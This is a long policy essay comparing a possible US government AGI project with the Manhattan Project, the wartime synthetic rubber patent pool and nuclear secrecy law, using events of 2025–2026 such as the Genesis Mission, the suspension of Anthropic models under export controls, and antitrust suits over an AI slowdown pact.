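|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal | The government | The government | The firms |
| Who paid | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Investors, lenders and customers |
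| Who owned the product | The government | The government | The firms |
| Who used it | The military | NASA | Businesses and the public |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold the weights of the leading American models. They employ the people who know how to train the next ones, and they own or rent the chips. They also have many customers, and in June 2026 Anthropic said it had deployed one of its models to "hundreds of millions of people". Subscriptions and usage fees bring in revenue, and the prospect of much more attracts investors.

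A firm that earns its revenue from private customers will mostly build what they will pay for. Governments want some of the same things, since a model that finds software bugs for a bank can also find them for an army. But an agency that needs something unusual, such as a model that works on a classified network, has to compete with the firm's other customers for its engineers' time. Threatening to cancel a contract also gives the agency little leverage. When NASA canceled an order, the work stopped, but a frontier firm that loses a federal contract can keep developing the same model for everyone else.

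The firm would also be much harder to replace than DuPont was. If Anthropic left a federal AGI project, it would take its weights, staff and computing contracts with it, and officials would have nothing to hand to another company. They could avoid this by insisting on DuPont's terms at the start, with the government owning whatever it paid for. But those terms would require a frontier firm to sign over its main product, whereas DuPont had no plutonium business to lose and did not want one.

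Commercial success also lets the government use technology that cost hundreds of billions of dollars to develop while paying only for what it uses. But according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the industry's concentration of power, big AI companies also want "ambitious and unconditional" government support, and use the race with China to make any restraint on them look as unpatriotic as blocking Apollo or the Manhattan Project. The historical projects are a poor precedent for unconditional support, since DuPont gave up its profits and patents when it worked on the Manhattan Project.

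### Will the government take over anyway?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that private leadership would not last. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a startup develop superintelligence. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also thought it the only sane option.

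Aschenbrenner first argues that if superintelligence could make existing weapons obsolete, officials would treat it as a defense project whoever had invented it. He then argues that a private company could not run such a project. In his view, a company cannot protect its weights from the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and its chief executive should not have sole command of the most powerful weapon in the world. Competition would also tempt every firm to neglect safety, and even a firm that wanted to slow down would need its rivals to do the same.

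The takeover he describes is gentler than nationalization. The Pentagon's relationship with the AI firms might resemble its relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the government might form a joint venture with the labs and the cloud companies. The labs would agree to merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Civilian uses of superintelligence would follow once the danger had passed. He notes that Boeing developed bombers with the military before it used the technology in the 707 airliner.

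Critics reply that the same reasoning would have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. Every tank and missile factory needs electricity, and a country without it would lose any modern war, yet private companies generated most of America's power from the start. Steel and computing are also essential to armies, and the government is only one customer for them. The Pentagon keeps the last few steps of production secret, such as a bomber's blueprints, while the electricity used to build the bomber is sold to anyone. On this view, an army could combine an ordinary commercial AI model with its own classified data and tools, and would not need to own the firm that trained it.

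Computing fits this reply less neatly than electricity does, since before private firms took the lead, public money paid for many early computers and for the network that grew into the internet. But computing still supports the main point, because the government relied heavily on it without keeping ownership of the industry.

The security argument is harder to answer. Stolen model weights, unlike stolen plans for a power station, are a finished product, and the thief needs only the chips to run them. The harm from a theft depends on how far the firm is ahead of its rivals. If rivals can download a model almost as good within four months or so, a theft gains them a few months. It would gain them far more if the firm had just trained a model that nobody else could match.

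Aschenbrenner expected an early demonstration of dangerous abilities, perhaps an AI that could hack critical systems by itself, to alarm Washington, and events so far have partly proved him right. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and the government's policy changed within two months. Mythos also weakens the electricity analogy a little, because officials were worried about what a commercial model could do as sold, without any secret military additions.

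But the labs have not merged, and their researchers have not moved to a secret site. Asked in September whether he would nationalize the frontier labs, President Trump said no. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it has not failed. He also expected AI to become a large commercial business before the government stepped in, and it has. That success makes a takeover harder, because to reserve the best models for itself, the government would now have to take them away from people who use them at work every day.

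### Profit, finance and the cost of stopping

The economic historian Adam Tooze argues that the Manhattan Project is the wrong comparison because AI is funded differently. His October 2026 column for the Financial Times, which Al Bayan published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), calls the wartime project a model of industrial policy run by state experts. AI, by contrast, came out of the private companies that built search engines and advertising algorithms, while research spending was moving from government to business. Technology companies at first paid for it from their own large cash reserves, then turned to Wall Street as the race to AGI grew more expensive.

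The central figures are therefore businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest, whereas in the 1940s they were scientists, soldiers and officials. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and asked for rules on the pace of development, people immediately suspected them of trying to protect their market position. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026), a newsletter that quotes the column, Tooze writes that today's dangerous technologies run on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering".

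The profit motive is not entirely new. Tooze himself notes that private contractors received much of the $5.5 trillion that the United States spent on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, and that they did their best to keep Washington alarmed so that the money would continue. DuPont's one-dollar fee for its Manhattan Project work was the exception. But AI firms have to persuade investors, rather than the government, to keep funding them, so Congress cannot end that spending by cutting a budget.

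Tooze also relays a remark by a colleague, Esteban Actis, that halting the Manhattan Project in 1942 would have had no noticeable effect on the American economy, while halting the AI boom in 2026 would bring the economy down. Tooze himself says that winding down the wartime project would not have caused a stock market crash.

The claim about the 1940s is right. The Manhattan Project had spent little by the end of 1942, and investors didn't know it existed, so they could hardly have sold shares because of it. Even at its peak in 1944, it took only about 0.4% of GDP, and the Army would have found other uses for the workers. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) quotes a projection that investment in data centers and related AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.6% of GDP a year, nine times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

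Actis goes too far in concluding that nobody has an incentive to slow down. Some of the firms' leaders have asked for a slower pace. The damage would also depend on what the government stopped. A ban on training more capable models would hurt share prices, perhaps badly, because those prices reflect hopes for future models. But firms could still sell their existing models and use the data centers to run them. Shutting down those services would do much more harm. Tooze and Actis are right that a government now has to consider all this before it acts, and that Roosevelt did not have to.

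### Has Washington become a tenant?

The opening section of Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission calls the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A month later, in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, Zhang Zhipeng (2025) argued that the order revealed how weak the government had become, and that America had gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant". Zhang Zhipeng wrote that the government seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents in the 1940s, but was now waiting in line to buy services that it did not own or understand.

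Zhang Zhipeng cites the wording of the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), as evidence. The order directs the Energy Department to arrange access to proprietary data, identify resources that industry partners could supply, and set policies on who owns the resulting inventions. It also contains the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times, which Zhang takes as a sign that the mission had no money of its own.

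Some of this evidence is weak. Executive orders routinely include a phrase about appropriations, because a president cannot spend money that Congress has not provided. A policy on ownership also does not mean that the government has given ownership away. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the department was to settle licensing, trade secrets and commercialization as well as ownership. The department could in principle have asked for the terms that DuPont accepted.

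The mission's first year is better evidence for Zhang Zhipeng's view than the order is. On October 8, 2026, technology companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). That day the Energy Department announced $159 million in new project awards (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). The firms' contribution was about fifteen times as large, although credits probably cost a company less to provide than their stated value, and the awards were only one round of funding.

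The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. That many separate grants look more like an ordinary research program than like Oak Ridge. In November, Darío Gil, who leads the mission, denied reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it, according to Clare Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Genesis is also a program to use AI in science, so it provides little evidence of how the government would behave if it wanted to control AGI, and the events of June 2026 provide better evidence.

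### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under the order's terms, the section on the framework did not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

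Ten days later, the government used export control law to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and thought the results were minor, since other public models could find the same software flaws.

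Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the directive's legal basis was probably a 2018 law on exports of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a license for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to firms that sell chip-making equipment to China, but it had never used one so broadly.

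Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2026). The directive had already affected a competitor. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but objected to making such arrangements permanent. The administration approved a general release in July.

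The progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), both describe the framework as de facto licensing. The Center calls it "voluntary" in name only. Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

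The US government took two of the world's best models off the market within hours, though it owned none of the company's shares or chips. A second company then changed its launch plans. Zhang Zhipeng was right about who owns the technology but underestimated the government's power over the firms that own it.

### Would a stake in the firms help?

Trump has also said the government might become a part owner of the AI labs. According to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026), Time asked him in an interview why the government didn't take shares in the labs, as it had in the chipmaker Intel. "I might. Maybe I could do that," he replied, adding that the 10% stake in Intel had made the government about $60 billion. OpenAI had reportedly offered a 5% stake in July. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake.

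At Hanford, the government owned the plant, the plutonium and the patents, but no part of DuPont. A 5% stake in OpenAI would instead give it a claim on profits and a small vote, but no right to the model weights and no power to choose what the company trains next. The main argument for a stake is that taxpayers would share in the gains.

A public stake in AI companies could also make the government a worse regulator. Officials who decide when a model may go on sale would have a financial reason to approve models from companies in which the public held shares and to delay those of competitors. The Center for American Progress already worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving that of a rival in which he or his family had invested. A public stake would create a similar conflict of interest, although the money would be public instead of private.

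### How much control is possible without ownership?

The government can influence AI development without owning any of it. It showed in June that it can delay a release and affect who gets early access. It can also buy services on its own terms when a firm wants the business. If it adopted the priority rating that the U.S.-China Commission recommended, it could put a project's chip orders ahead of other customers'.

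These powers work much better for stopping a firm than for directing one. The June directive could keep Fable 5 from customers, but it could not make Anthropic build a safer model or work on a problem that mattered to the Energy Department. It also did not stop the company's American researchers from using the models internally, so work on the next model could continue. If the greatest danger comes from AI systems that speed up AI research inside a firm, a control that applies only at release comes too late.

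A government that doesn't own the AI projects also depends on others for information about them. The Commerce Department reportedly acted after Amazon sent the administration a report on the jailbreak, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). Amazon builds data centers with Anthropic and is also a large AI company itself. Whatever Amazon's motives, officials were relying on one firm's account of another's product, and Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Groves had Army officers at every Manhattan Project site and could inspect the work himself. The NSA's tests should help, but they measure hacking ability and would miss other dangers.

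The legal footing is weak as well. J. Benton Heath argues in Just Security that a true licensing system would need support from an existing law or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block one imposed without it. The administration has avoided that test by making requests that firms have so far chosen not to refuse. They have good reason to cooperate while the government can send another letter, and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate matter. But this kind of control depends on officials' case-by-case decisions. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls it a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without spelling out the rules.

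Congress could make the government's power to stop a release more dependable without buying anything. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe deployments if a statute makes the process transparent and fair. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction to be temporary, public, and open to challenge in court. Control over what firms research would cost more, because the government would have to contract for it and pay enough to make up for the commercial work the firms gave up.

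Such a law would do little about models that anyone can download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, so export controls have to target something else, such as the supply of chips. Thorlin (2026) adds in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because every customer reached it through computers that the company controlled. If it had published the weights, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept using the model despite the directive.

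## Could rival firms be made to pool their work, as in the synthetic rubber program?

Aschenbrenner expected the AI labs to merge under government pressure. The labs could instead stay separate and share their technology, as competing American tire, oil and chemical companies did during the Second World War. Those companies pooled patents and technical knowledge to make synthetic rubber in government-owned plants.

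### How the country ran short of rubber

Before the war the United States used about half of the world's natural rubber, and nearly all of it came from Southeast Asia. Most went into tires, but a tank needed about a ton of rubber and a battleship 75 tons, according to American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*. Japan took Singapore in February 1942 and most of the region's plantations soon after. That cut off 97% of the American supply, as Field (2025) recounts in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*. The American stockpile peaked that April at about 634,000 tons, less than ten months' consumption at the 1941 rate.

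Standard Oil of New Jersey had been urging the military to prepare since early 1939. It held the American rights to Buna S, a German synthetic rubber suitable for car tires. In 1940 government advisers proposed plants that would make 100,000 tons a year and cost about $100 million. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's main lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, doubted that the country would lose its rubber imports and disliked spending public money on expensive plants. He cut the plan to $25 million, canceled it in February 1941, and after protests offered four pilot plants with a combined output of 10,000 tons a year. In May, under pressure from other officials, he raised that to 40,000 tons. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, nobody had started building a plant to make butadiene, the ingredient that proved hardest to produce.

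Field calculates that the government could have replaced all the wartime synthetic rubber by stockpiling more natural rubber beforehand, for about $780 million. That figure is probably too low, because it assumes the price would have stayed at 20 cents a pound while the United States bought more than a year's worth of extra imports. But even a much smaller purchase would have made the next two years less dangerous.

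### What the companies agreed to share

Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, had blocked earlier plans. In 1940 Standard proposed a cooperative program with the tire makers and then a scheme for sharing patents and royalties, but fear of prosecution had ended both by April. On December 19, 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, Attorney General Francis Biddle approved a plan to exempt the rubber companies from antitrust law so they could pool their patents, according to American Affairs.

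In *Synthetic Rubber* (1959), the economist Robert Solo, who studied the program for a Senate subcommittee, describes two more forceful options that officials passed over. They could have seized the patents and left the companies to sue for compensation, or ordered the companies to pool their patents and let arbitrators set the royalties later. Companies would have fought a seizure, and arbitration would have left both sides unsure what the patents would cost. The government instead negotiated through the Rubber Reserve Company, a subsidiary of Jones's agency.

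The terms differed from one stage of production to the next. For the last stage, joining butadiene and styrene into long chains to make Buna S, the companies licensed their patents to the government, which let every participant use them free of charge. Standard and the four largest tire makers, Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and U.S. Rubber, also set up a technical committee to exchange results. All the plants made one standard product, which the government named GR-S.

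Butadiene producers kept more of their independence. The government paid them a fixed royalty of one-eighth of a cent per pound, which they divided according to whose patents they used. A technical adviser passed information between them, but a company could ask for a competitor's useful data only if it already knew the competitor had it. The adviser worked part-time, arbitrated the companies' patent disputes, and was Rubber Reserve's entire technical staff.

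The government paid for nearly all of the 51 plants and leased them to the companies for a dollar a year. The companies ran them under cost-plus contracts, as DuPont did at Hanford.

### The quarrel over Standard Oil

Standard had obtained Buna S through a long partnership with I.G. Farben, the German chemical giant. The two companies had agreed to stay out of each other's main business. In September 1939, just after war broke out in Europe, they split their joint patents, and Standard took the rights for the United States and the British and French empires.

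In March 1942 Thurman Arnold, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, told a Senate committee that this cartel had caused the rubber shortage by keeping other American firms out. Roosevelt exempted Standard from antitrust action a few days later. The government also seized the Buna S patents as German property. Standard disputed the seizure until 1943, when it gave Rubber Reserve a free license for the life of the patents.

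Arnold overstated the case. Standard had lobbied for three years for a synthetic rubber industry, and Jones had done more than anyone to delay it. But Standard had also used legal pressure to make Goodrich and Goodyear give up their own versions of synthetic rubber, so Arnold had reason to distrust it.

In July Arnold sent a second warning, saying that people with ties to Standard and its partners were steering the program's technical choices. Solo found no conspiracy. The companies dominated the program because they had created it, and the government had nobody who could check their advice. Engineers from different oil companies disagreed about the best way to make butadiene, always along company lines. Solo found no case of a Standard engineer preferring the rival Houdry process. A government that asked AI companies which training method a national project should use would have the same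 problem unless it had its own experts.

The biggest technical choice was whether to make butadiene from petroleum or from grain alcohol. The oil companies preferred petroleum, which was cheaper in the long run, and farm-state senators preferred grain. In July 1942 Congress voted to create a separate agency to make rubber from farm alcohol. Roosevelt vetoed the bill and appointed a Rubber Survey Committee of three: the financier Bernard Baruch, Karl Compton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Conant, who was also helping to oversee the bomb project.

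The Baruch committee reported in 35 days. It kept most of the existing plan but raised the target to 845,000 tons of Buna S a year. To save tires, it recommended nationwide gasoline rationing and a speed limit of 35 miles per hour. It also found that nobody was clearly in charge, and recommended a single administrator with full authority over making synthetic rubber. Roosevelt appointed William Jeffers, a railroad president, as rubber director.

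### What the program produced

The economic historian Jochen Streb compared the American program with Germany's. These figures for Buna S production, in metric tons, come from Streb, in *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?*

| Year | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 231 | 65,889 |
| 1942 | 3,781 | 94,166 |
| 1943 | 185,175 | 110,569 |
| 1944 | 680,992 | 97,493 |
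| 1945 | 730,914 | not given |

American synthetic rubber output rose 180-fold in two years, but in 1943, when Baruch's committee expected the shortage to be most dangerous, it reached only about 40% of the committee's target. Most of the petroleum plants opened late or ran below capacity. The alcohol plants supplied about 83% of the butadiene in 1943, and some eventually produced twice their design capacity. Field doubts that the Allies could have invaded France in June 1944 without them. The alcohol plants served as a backup, as parallel routes did at Oak Ridge, but they were built partly because of the farm lobby.

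The effect of pooling is hard to separate from that of government money and wartime priority. Companies shared most fully in the last step of production, which caused little trouble, and less fully in making butadiene, which delayed the whole program. This fits the idea that sharing helped, but the last step was also easier. Pooling certainly removed a legal obstacle, since seven companies could build plants for the same product without first fighting over who owned the recipe.

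The synthetic rubber program cost either about a third as much as the Manhattan Project or about the same, depending on whether the cost of running the plants is included. American Affairs gives the lower figure, which matches the roughly $700 million spent on building the plants, compared with the Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion. The blog Conversable Economist, summarizing Field, gives the higher one. Field adds $1.46 billion for running the plants, at $2 million a day for two years, for a total of $2.16 billion.

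The Manhattan Project's total includes running costs, so comparing it with the cost of the rubber plants alone makes the rubber program look too cheap. It spent roughly $1.3 billion on construction by the end of 1945, so the rubber plants cost a little over half as much to build. Field's estimate of the rubber program's running costs may be somewhat high. Streb's figures for the cost per pound imply running costs of about $1 billion from 1943 to 1945, which would bring the program's total to around $1.7 billion.

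### Selling the plants

The government kept the plants for a decade after the war, but the sharing agreements ended sooner. Congress ended the GR-S agreement in 1946, and the butadiene agreement lapsed in 1952. Government research contracts still required companies to share many of their later results.

The companies running the plants expected to bid for them one day. Solo points out that this gave them a reason to equip the plants with processes they held strong patents on, even when a competitor's process was better. Congress authorized the sale in 1953, and it went ahead in 1955. Of the plants that made GR-S, only the one in Los Angeles attracted more than one bid. At the others, the only bids came from the company already running the plant or from its owners.

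### Did pooling discourage invention?

A company in the rubber program had little to gain from a better process, because the government covered the company's costs and paid it the same fee and royalty whether or not it invented anything. A butadiene producer was better off keeping a worse method than adopting a competitor's better one, since the savings would go to the government and the competitor could claim part of the producer's royalty.

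By 1952 the government had spent about $41 million on synthetic rubber research, roughly 60% of it at private companies. Yet Solo found that the two most important postwar advances came from companies that had no government research contract at the time.

The first was "cold rubber", which wears better because manufacturers form it at a lower temperature. Goodrich held nine prewar patents on the process and had put them all into the pool. Its researchers told Solo they had not pursued it after the war because their government contract left them no way to profit from it. Phillips Petroleum, which was planning to enter the rubber business and had no such contract, developed the process from German research.

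The second was oil-extended rubber, which replaces some of the expensive ingredients with cheap oil. A Goodrich chemist named Pfau had the idea, but his managers were not interested, so he took it to General Tire. General ran a government plant and would have had to disclose anything it tried there, so it developed the process in Canada with a company called Polymer. Phillips and General later accepted government research contracts, and Solo found no record of another important invention from either.

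Government researchers never achieved their overriding goal, a synthetic rubber that could replace natural rubber in truck and aircraft tires. Six months after the plants were sold, Goodrich, Goodyear and Firestone each announced that they had developed one.

Streb agrees that sharing led American firms to hold back their best ideas. I.G. Farben kept its patents and had no domestic competitor. By the end of the war, it had worked out cold rubber and ways of extending rubber with oil. The Americans learned of this only when they inspected German plants and laboratories.

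Streb also compares costs. The German government effectively set a fixed price for rubber, so I.G. Farben kept whatever it saved. Costs at its main plant fell by 36% between 1939 and early 1944. American costs fell by about the same proportion between 1943 and 1945, but Streb attributes this almost entirely to the switch from alcohol to cheaper petroleum. If all the butadiene had been made with petroleum from the start, American costs would have stayed at about 14 cents a pound.

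This evidence is weaker than it looks. Streb cites Solo for the American firms' research behavior, so the two studies are not fully independent. The cost comparison is between one German plant and the average of fifteen American plants, and two-thirds of the German saving came in the first year, when output was growing fast. Streb also does not establish how much slave labor lowered German costs. The comparison mainly tests fixed prices against cost-plus contracts, and a government could pool patents under either.

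The timing of the 1955 announcements is suggestive but not conclusive. Goodrich's process used a type of catalyst that the German chemist Karl Ziegler had discovered only in 1953, so the company could not have been hiding a finished product for ten years. There were also good reasons not to adopt cold rubber during the war, since refrigeration equipment was scarce and tire makers did not want to change their methods again during an emergency.

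American Affairs takes a much more favorable view, crediting government funding with tremendous innovation and noting that companies were selling ninety varieties of GR-S by 1953. But these were all variations on one material, which is compatible with Solo's complaint that the program produced no major new materials.

Solo's case is more persuasive for the years after 1945, when the country had time to look for something better. During the war itself, the loss of incentive probably did little harm, since the army needed huge quantities of a material that already existed. Field criticizes the wartime program for its late start and its choice of petroleum, neither of which resulted from sharing.

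Solo's evidence does not count against public ownership as such, either. The Canadian government owned Polymer, but the company had to make a profit to survive. Polymer also worked out how to stop butyl, another synthetic rubber, from cracking in the cold, while Standard, which held the American patents, had little to gain from improving butyl.

### Would the arrangement suit AI firms?

The rubber companies pooled what they needed to make a known material. I.G. Farben had invented Buna S in 1929 and was mass-producing it ten years later, so the Americans had a recipe and proof that it worked. Nobody has a proven recipe for AGI. A pool of AI companies could quickly spread the best existing training methods, but competitors already tend to catch up within months. If AGI needs a new idea, pooling might delay AGI by removing the reward for finding that idea.

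The rubber companies also had little to lose by sharing patents. Synthetic rubber made up less than 1% of American rubber consumption in 1941, and the tire makers were about to run out of natural rubber, their main raw material. Sharing helped them stay open, and the government then guaranteed to buy what they made. AI firms would have to share the knowledge behind products they already sell, and their customers could quickly switch to a competitor.

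Standard is the closest match to a leading AI firm because it had the most valuable technology. It fought the government over Buna S for about a year. It also kept butyl largely to itself, giving the government free use only during the war and charging royalties of 3 to 5% afterwards. The tire makers, which had less to give up, cooperated more readily.

The emergency hit all the tire makers at once, but an AI emergency might not hit every AI firm at once. If China took the lead, or one American lab had a serious accident, the strongest firm would have the most to lose by sharing and the weakest would have the most to gain. The strongest firm would probably share only if it were compelled to or paid a great deal.

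Patents are also much easier to pool than most of what AI companies know. A patent is already public, so a pool only has to grant permission. AI firms keep their most valuable knowledge secret, in code, training data, records of failed experiments and the judgment of experienced staff. The rubber program shared this kind of knowledge poorly. Streb notes that many small improvements depended on particular employees, and other plants could copy the improvements only if those employees came to teach them. AI companies would probably have to exchange researchers, and a firm could comply with every written request while keeping its best people on private work.

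A temporary pool would make this worse. Any AI company that expected to compete again in three years would have a strong reason to save its best ideas until then. The government could reduce the problem by paying large prizes for useful inventions and hiring enough experts to recognize them, neither of which Rubber Reserve did.

### What antitrust law allows

AI companies face the legal risk that worried Standard in 1940. On September 18, 2026, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of subscriptions. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs date most of the alleged coordination to September 12. That day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published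 an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation.

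*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the case rests on the companies' public statements. Leaders can praise the same idea on the same day without having made a deal. But the companies were also talking in private. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A court may want to know what they discussed, since companies can talk about safety without agreeing to slow down.

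Amodei anticipated the problem and, in his essay, asked the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, with a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for a waiver. AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. According to the headline, the administration thinks the companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

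Companies may not need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether that law is enough or whether regulators should give clearer guidance. Guidance would help companies that want to compare safety tests. It would be much less useful to companies that want to agree to develop AI more slowly, because courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce.

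The rubber program is a poor precedent for a slowdown waiver for the same reason. Biddle's exemption let companies cooperate to make more of a material the country badly needed, and the government owned the plants and bought the rubber. Under a slowdown waiver, companies would cooperate to release less while keeping their products and profits. There may be good safety reasons to allow that, but Congress would have to accept them on their own merits. An exemption for a joint effort to build AGI would be closer to the wartime one, particularly if the government set the terms and outside companies could join.

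Congress has considered narrower measures than forced pooling. In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bipartisan bill that would let AI labs share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

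Threat information would be the easiest knowledge for AI companies to pool on the rubber program's terms. If hackers find a way around one model's safeguards, the same trick may work on others, so every firm has a reason to want the warning. A firm that shares the warning gives away little it could sell.

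## Can AI knowledge be kept secret, as nuclear knowledge was?

AI companies lose little by sharing a warning about hackers, but their training methods and model weights are much more valuable, and a government running an AGI project would want to keep both from China. The obvious precedent is nuclear secrecy, which began as an informal agreement among physicists and led to a law that makes some ideas secret as soon as anyone has them.

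### From voluntary silence to compartments

In February 1939, weeks after the news of fission, Szilard began urging physicists in the United States, Britain and France not to publish results that pointed toward a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. On April 22 it reported in *Nature* that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Ord thinks nobody could have contained the news by then.

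Physicists were better at keeping fission research secret in 1940. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how Szilard and others held back several papers and raised the matter with the government's uranium committee. At the committee's April meeting, an admiral told them to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, because the government would do nothing. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a separate committee to review fission papers before journals printed them. It sent sensitive papers to only a few researchers, and the journals were to publish them later under their original dates so that nobody would lose credit.

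One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor, and another explained how a reactor could make plutonium. Quist suggests that the German program, which had wrongly rejected graphite, might have gone quite differently if its physicists had read them. But Ord mentions two facts that make withholding the papers look less important. Soviet physicists published the graphite finding in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Germany also worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb independently that July, about two months after the Americans.

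Compartmentalization followed in 1940, when the civilian scientists who ran American war research adopted a rule that each person would receive only the classified information needed for his own task. Quist finds that the scientists introduced the rule to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets, though many people later blamed the Army for it. Groves enforced the rule throughout the Manhattan Project. It significantly delayed the work at least once and allegedly brought Y-12 close to an accidental chain reaction.

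### The Smyth Report and Restricted Data

Groves knew his scientists would scatter after the war and some would talk. He had the physicist Henry Smyth write a public account of the project, so that everyone would know which facts they could discuss and the government could prosecute anyone who revealed anything else. The Smyth Report went on sale on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion.

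The first release also contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the second release. According to Ord, Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem mattered.

Congress then had to decide what should stay secret in peacetime. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Legislators found that line very hard to draw, and in February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 controlled nearly everything. Its new category, Restricted Data, covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissile material and its use to generate power. The only exception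 was information that the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission chose to release.

Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen produced it without ever seeing a government document. This doctrine is called "born secret" or "born classified". Other government information becomes secret only when an official decides that it needs protection. Quist points out that a person without a security clearance could create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it.

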